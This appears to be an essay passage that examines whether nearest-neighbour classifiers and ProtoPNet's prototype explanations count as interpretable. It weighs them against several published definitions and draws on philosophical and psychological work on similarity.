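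Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, denies that interpretability can have an all-purpose definition. In her view, an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or fits what people know about the field. She treats case-based reasoning as a major class of such models, alongside logical rules and linear models. For photographs, she takes her standard from the way experts explain a difficult visual judgment to each other, by pointing to parts of the image and saying why those parts mattered. A network that does the same is interpretable by this standard, and she calls ProtoPNet's prototypes and weighted similarities "the actual computations of the model". Rudin and colleagues later distinguished fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partially interpretable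 ones, and they often prefer full interpretability.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning: definitions, methods, and applications*, define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. An explanation must also have descriptive accuracy, meaning that it correctly captures what the model has learned. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025) reports a similar view from Zhou and Danks, who hold that a model is interpretable for engineers, for users or for the people its decisions affect, rather than intrinsically, and that these groups have different needs.

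Some recent definitions are more exact. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that designers can't work out from earlier definitions what to build. It calls a function interpretable if the function and its user reach the same results from the same inputs.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concerns models that produce text, but one can apply its conditions to images too. The variables in the explanation must be part of the computation that produces the output. The explanation must also predict what happens when somebody intervenes, for instance by hiding a word. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the change implied by the explanation alone, the definition requires

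|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where ξ is a chosen tolerance. The interventions must also be of a kind that the model's training supports.

### The three classifiers under each definition

Of the verdicts below, only Rudin's view of ProtoPNet comes from someone who wrote one of the definitions. For some of the others, the opposite verdict would also be reasonable.

| Criterion | Clinic with 40 cases | Clinic with a million cases | ProtoPNet |
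|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes | No | No |
| Decomposability | Yes | Yes | Only the final sum |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | Yes | Only the last stage of training |
| Form suited to the field | Fully interpretable | Probably fully interpretable | Partially interpretable |
| Relevant knowledge | For one patient | For one patient | Depends on the viewer |
| User and model reach the same result | Yes | Yes, with a computer to search the file | From the scores, but hardly from the pictures |
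| Explanation predicts interventions | Yes | Yes, if it includes the next-nearest cases | For changes to prototypes, not to photographs |

A person can rank the clinic's 40 cases with two subtractions, two squares and one addition for each, or 200 steps. At ten seconds a step, this takes about half an hour. A million cases would take about 19 months without a break. ProtoPNet's comparisons alone, with embeddings of 128 numbers, would take about 12 years, and the person would first have to do the backbone's calculations. Lipton notes that a model, such as a decision tree, may be too large to take in even though each answer needs only a short calculation. Sorting the million cases by width would also shorten the calculation, because the person could skip every case whose width alone was too different. The larger clinic's classifier might therefore pass a weaker test of simulatability.

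Decomposability does not depend on size. Every entry in either clinic's file is a width or a border score, and the only other component is the distance, which somebody has to justify, as the rescaling example showed. In ProtoPNet, the pixels and the final weights have clear meanings, but the 128 numbers in an embedding have no names, and Lipton says that anonymous features disqualify a model. The prototype's picture might explain its numbers, but the experiments on similarity provide mixed evidence for this at best.

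The clinic's programs have no training that could go wrong, and anyone can work out what adding a case will do. ProtoPNet has a guarantee of this kind only for the last stage of training, where the problem is convex. The form of the larger clinic's model probably counts as fully interpretable in Rudin and colleagues' sense, because a person can understand a calculation without being able to repeat it a million times. ProtoPNet is at most partially interpretable because nobody can follow the backbone's calculations.

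Even the small clinic's program is less interpretable than one might expect under the definition that Murdoch and colleagues give. The nearest case and its distance describe exactly what the program did, but they show little about how width and border relate to cancer. They may still be what a doctor with one patient wants. Murdoch and colleagues contrast such a doctor with an engineer checking a classifier for racial discrimination, who would need much more than one neighbour. They also warn against interpreting any part of a model that changes when the data or the model change slightly. That counts against ProtoPNet, whose prototypes can differ from one training run to the next, and against relying on a single neighbour among 40.

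Whether a classifier meets the criterion in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* depends partly on what the user receives as input. In the user studies, people could usually predict ProtoPNet's answer when they saw the prototypes' class numbers and scores, but not when they saw only pictures.

The condition about interventions gives a similarly divided result. ProtoPNet's explanation predicts exactly what happens if somebody removes the woodpecker's head prototype. It doesn't predict what happens if somebody paints the red head grey in the photograph, since the head's score of 6.499 might depend on the colour, the outline or something else. A designer could exclude this intervention on the grounds that the training data contained no grey woodpeckers, but the model would then pass only because the designer had chosen an easy set of interventions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language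 Models* at least makes this choice explicit, because it defines inherent interpretability relative to a stated family of interventions. It also requires a description of what each concept in the explanation means, whereas ProtoPNet provides pictures.

### A case that someone can look up

The argument for transparency is that the cited case was used to make the decision and is a real record. A doctor who doubts the label can open the file on the most similar lump, read the biopsy report and perhaps find a mistake in it. A heat map gives the doctor no comparable record to check.

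This matters most to someone who wants to challenge a decision. Lipton says an explanation helps them only if it rests on claims that could turn out false, and if there is a natural way to change the decision when they do. "The nearest case on file was benign" is such a claim. If a later biopsy showed that the lump was malignant, the clinic would correct one entry and the program's answer would change. With five neighbours, one correction changes the answer only when the vote was three to two. Lipton complained in 2016 that little published work on interpretability dealt with contesting decisions, so this is a point in favour of neighbours. However, the record belongs to another patient, and the person challenging the decision may have no right to read it.

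ProtoPNet's users can also check that a stored patch comes from a correctly labelled photograph, and they can ask for a bad prototype to be switched off. Rudin and colleagues point out that switching prototypes off may bias the model towards the classes that have more of them left. They would rather replace a bad prototype, such as one that shows text on a mammogram, but they list how to do so without retraining the whole model as an open problem.

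The claim that most needs checking is that the head in the new image resembles the stored one in a way that helps identify the species. ProtoPNet shows both heads but does not describe the resemblance specifically enough for anyone to disprove it.

### The work done by the embedding

Critics say that most of the difficult computation happens in the embedding, and that the comparison after it is simple. An ordinary image network usually ends in a simple weighted sum too, and people don't call it transparent for that reason. ProtoPNet's advantage is that each term in its sum comes with a picture.

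Rudin objects that saliency maps don't show what the network did with the highlighted region. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog. Her own objection applies to ProtoPNet with little change. ProtoPNet also shows the user a stored patch and a score, but if the highlighted region is a head, the user still learns only that the network placed it close to another head.

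In a figure caption, Rudin and colleagues nearly concede the point. They write that one reason for the label is that "(the network thinks that) its head looks like a prototypical head". The words in brackets turn a claim about two birds, which an ornithologist could dispute, into a claim about the latent space.

A defender can answer that one opaque step doesn't make the others opaque. The clinic's border scores might come from a radiologist who cannot say how she recognises an irregular border, and few people would call the clinic's program a black box for that reason. This reply is fair, and it supports the idea of partial interpretability. But the radiologist is scoring a named feature, so a colleague can look at the same lump and give a second opinion, which nobody can do for the 57th number in an embedding.

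### Similar in what respect

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, first published in 1970, calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He observes that at an airport, a spectator may compare bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, so each will find different bags alike. Saying that two things are similar is therefore incomplete until someone specifies in what respect.

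Counting all the properties that two things share doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose that any set of things counts as a property, and take five birds. A set that contains the first two birds may include or leave out each of the other three, so there are 2³, or 8, such sets. In general, any two of *n* things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so no pair is more alike than any other until somebody decides which properties matter. Most of these sets may not be properties in any ordinary sense, but to exclude them, one must again decide which properties matter, and the answer changes with the purpose.

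A classifier's distance specifies exactly in what respect two cases are similar. In the clinic, they are similar in width and border score. ProtoPNet's distance is just as definite, so Goodman's argument does not show that its scores are meaningless. But ProtoPNet compares 128 unnamed numbers, so a user who reads "this looks like that" has to decide for herself in what respect the two are alike.

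Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, give the best-known reply from psychology. They accept that things are similar only in some respect, but deny that this makes similarity empty, because comparing two things helps to determine the relevant respects. They suggest that when researchers ask people how similar two things are, people answer the slightly different question of in what ways the things are similar.

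In one of their experiments, people judged Doberman pinschers to be more like raccoons than like sharks. But when others had to place the Doberman in a group, they preferred one with a boar, a lion and a shark to one with a boar, a lion and a raccoon, apparently because comparing it with the first group brought out that all of them are ferocious. Context can have a similar effect. People rated a snake and a raccoon as much more alike when they thought of them as pets than when they had no context. Psychologists can study and partly predict how these judgments vary.

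The reply works better for human similarity judgments than for ProtoPNet's. Medin and colleagues argue against models that represent things as points in a space and measure similarity by distance, because these models leave out how people align and reinterpret features as they compare things. ProtoPNet is a model of this kind. It computes an image patch's embedding once and compares that same embedding with all 2,000 prototypes.

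A person who sees two matched heads, though, does compare them in the way Medin and colleagues describe, and usually finds something they share. This would explain why matched patches seem so intelligible, even when one shows a bird's eye and the other a headlight. The respect in which she finds them similar comes from her own comparison and may have had no effect on the score.

Medin and colleagues also concede to the critics that if people's goals and theories determine what counts as similar, then those goals and theories, rather than similarity, explain the categories. *The role of similarity in categorization* takes the middle position that similarity can at least partly explain many categories. For a prototype model, the practical answer to Goodman is to say in what respect an input resembles a prototype, for instance by measuring how much the similarity score depends on hue. Researchers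 have tried this, but only for a few features chosen in advance.

### The next case

A neighbour may explain one answer without letting a user anticipate the next, because the file on the nearest lump contains no general rule. Rudin describes a model with three rules that does let users anticipate its answers. It predicts that everyone with more than three prior offences will be arrested again within two years, and anybody can apply this to the next person.

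The clinic can improve on this by also showing the nearest case with the other label. In the earlier example, the benign case was 0.10 away and the malignant one 0.20. If the new lump moved by a distance *r*, the benign case would be at most 0.10 + *r* away and the malignant one at least 0.20 − *r*, so the label cannot change if *r* is below 0.05. This gives the doctor a rule in terms she can read. ProtoPNet's latent space also has a region around each photograph where the label stays the same, but nobody can tell by looking which other photographs fall inside it. Hoffmann and colleagues changed the labels with alterations that people could not see.

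A further question is why resemblance to past cases should tell us anything about new ones. Goodman invented the word "grue", which, roughly, applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue if not. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, yet we expect the next one to be green. Quine (1969) says the intuitive reason is similarity, since two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones of which only one is green. But he considers a general notion of similarity scientifically dubious. In machine learning, Lebowitz (1986) raised the related worry that generalisations from similar examples may reflect coincidences, although he defended such methods.

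The compression in the bird photographs was a coincidence of this sort. Rules can depend on coincidences too, but a person who reads a rule about prior offences at least knows what would have to stay the same for it to keep working. With learned neighbours, the main evidence that the classifier will keep working is its accuracy on new photographs, and that covers only photographs taken and stored in the same way.

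### Doctors and judges

Doctors often cite case studies to support a treatment, as Lipton notes, and judges in many countries cite earlier judgments. It may seem unfair to demand more than this from a classifier's explanations.

However, a judge who follows a precedent normally says which facts make it relevant. The losing side can then argue that some difference between the cases matters more, and lawyers can hold the court to its stated reason in later cases. A neighbour shown without a reason allows neither. Cunningham and Nugent (2009) describe the same problem in case-based software in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, where they say that a user given only the nearest neighbour may not see why it is relevant. They recommend showing the case that explains best, which may not be the nearest one. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, that would weaken the claim that the case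 shown determined the classification.

The similarities people notice also depend on their expertise. Medin and colleagues cite research in which novices sorted physics problems by surface features, while experts sorted them by underlying principles. An experienced doctor may therefore notice a relevant similarity between two cases where a student notices only a superficial one.

However, people's stated reasons are not always their real ones. Lipton mentions college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination by race or gender. He concludes that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency, and that if we are interpretable at all, it is in the post-hoc sense. The comparison with doctors and judges therefore gives us good reason to think that cases can be useful explanations, but little reason to think that they make a decision transparent,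 since doctors and judges are not transparent either.

### Whether transparency is the right aim

Some philosophers doubt that the question deserves so much attention. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argued that people want interpretability for the sake of other things, such as avoiding discrimination, and that they should pursue these directly where better means exist. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly argues that opacity in medicine is a problem insofar as it may get in the way of making sure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, or of helping clinicians and machines decide well together. Sarkar goes further in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* and says that models can be useful even when both the model and its explanation are incorrect.

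Looking at prototypes has helped with Grote's first purpose, checking whether a model will work elsewhere, at least once, when it revealed the shortcut in the hip-fracture model. Rudin describes a similar case in which a network had picked up on the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the equipment and not the disease. She says that an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have revealed this. That is probably too confident, given how easily compression escaped notice in the bird pictures. The evidence for Grote's second purpose is weaker, since explanations made no reliable difference to the clinicians' errors in the ultrasound study.

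Rudin and colleagues write that an interpretable model allows people to decide whether to trust it; they do not claim that it creates trust. They also accept that interpretability is probably unnecessary where little is at stake or where a person can easily check the result. This brings them closer to Krishnan and Grote than the titles of their papers might suggest. They still differ about high-stakes uses, where Rudin wants designers to try an interpretable model first.

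### Disagreements about words and about facts

Much of the dispute over ProtoPNet is about what "transparent" means. It can mean simulatable, which ProtoPNet's designers don't claim of the whole network, or it can mean that the displayed scores produced the label, which the critics don't deny. Baniecki and Biecek call prototype networks uninterpretable and Rudin calls them interpretable, yet they could agree on every step of the computation. Lipton's advice would remove most of this disagreement. He asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to choose a specific definition, and then to show directly that the model satisfies it or, for post-hoc explanations, to give evidence that they achieve a stated objective.

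The choice of word could still have consequences. Rudin considers a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. If a government adopted this rule with Rudin's definition of interpretability, which includes prototype networks, a hospital might have to replace an ordinary network with a prototype network whose explanations its doctors could misread. If the definition required decomposability, the prototype network might count as a black box too.

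Other disagreements are factual, such as whether the likeness a person sees between two patches is usually what raised the score. Defenders expect that it is, and critics expect that it often isn't. The evidence so far consists mostly of selected examples, attacks and ratings of similarity. A more direct test would be to show people a matched pair, ask them what the two patches have in common, change only that feature in the new photograph, and measure how far the score falls. Nauta and colleagues' method already covers the last two steps for five features, altering them one at a time.
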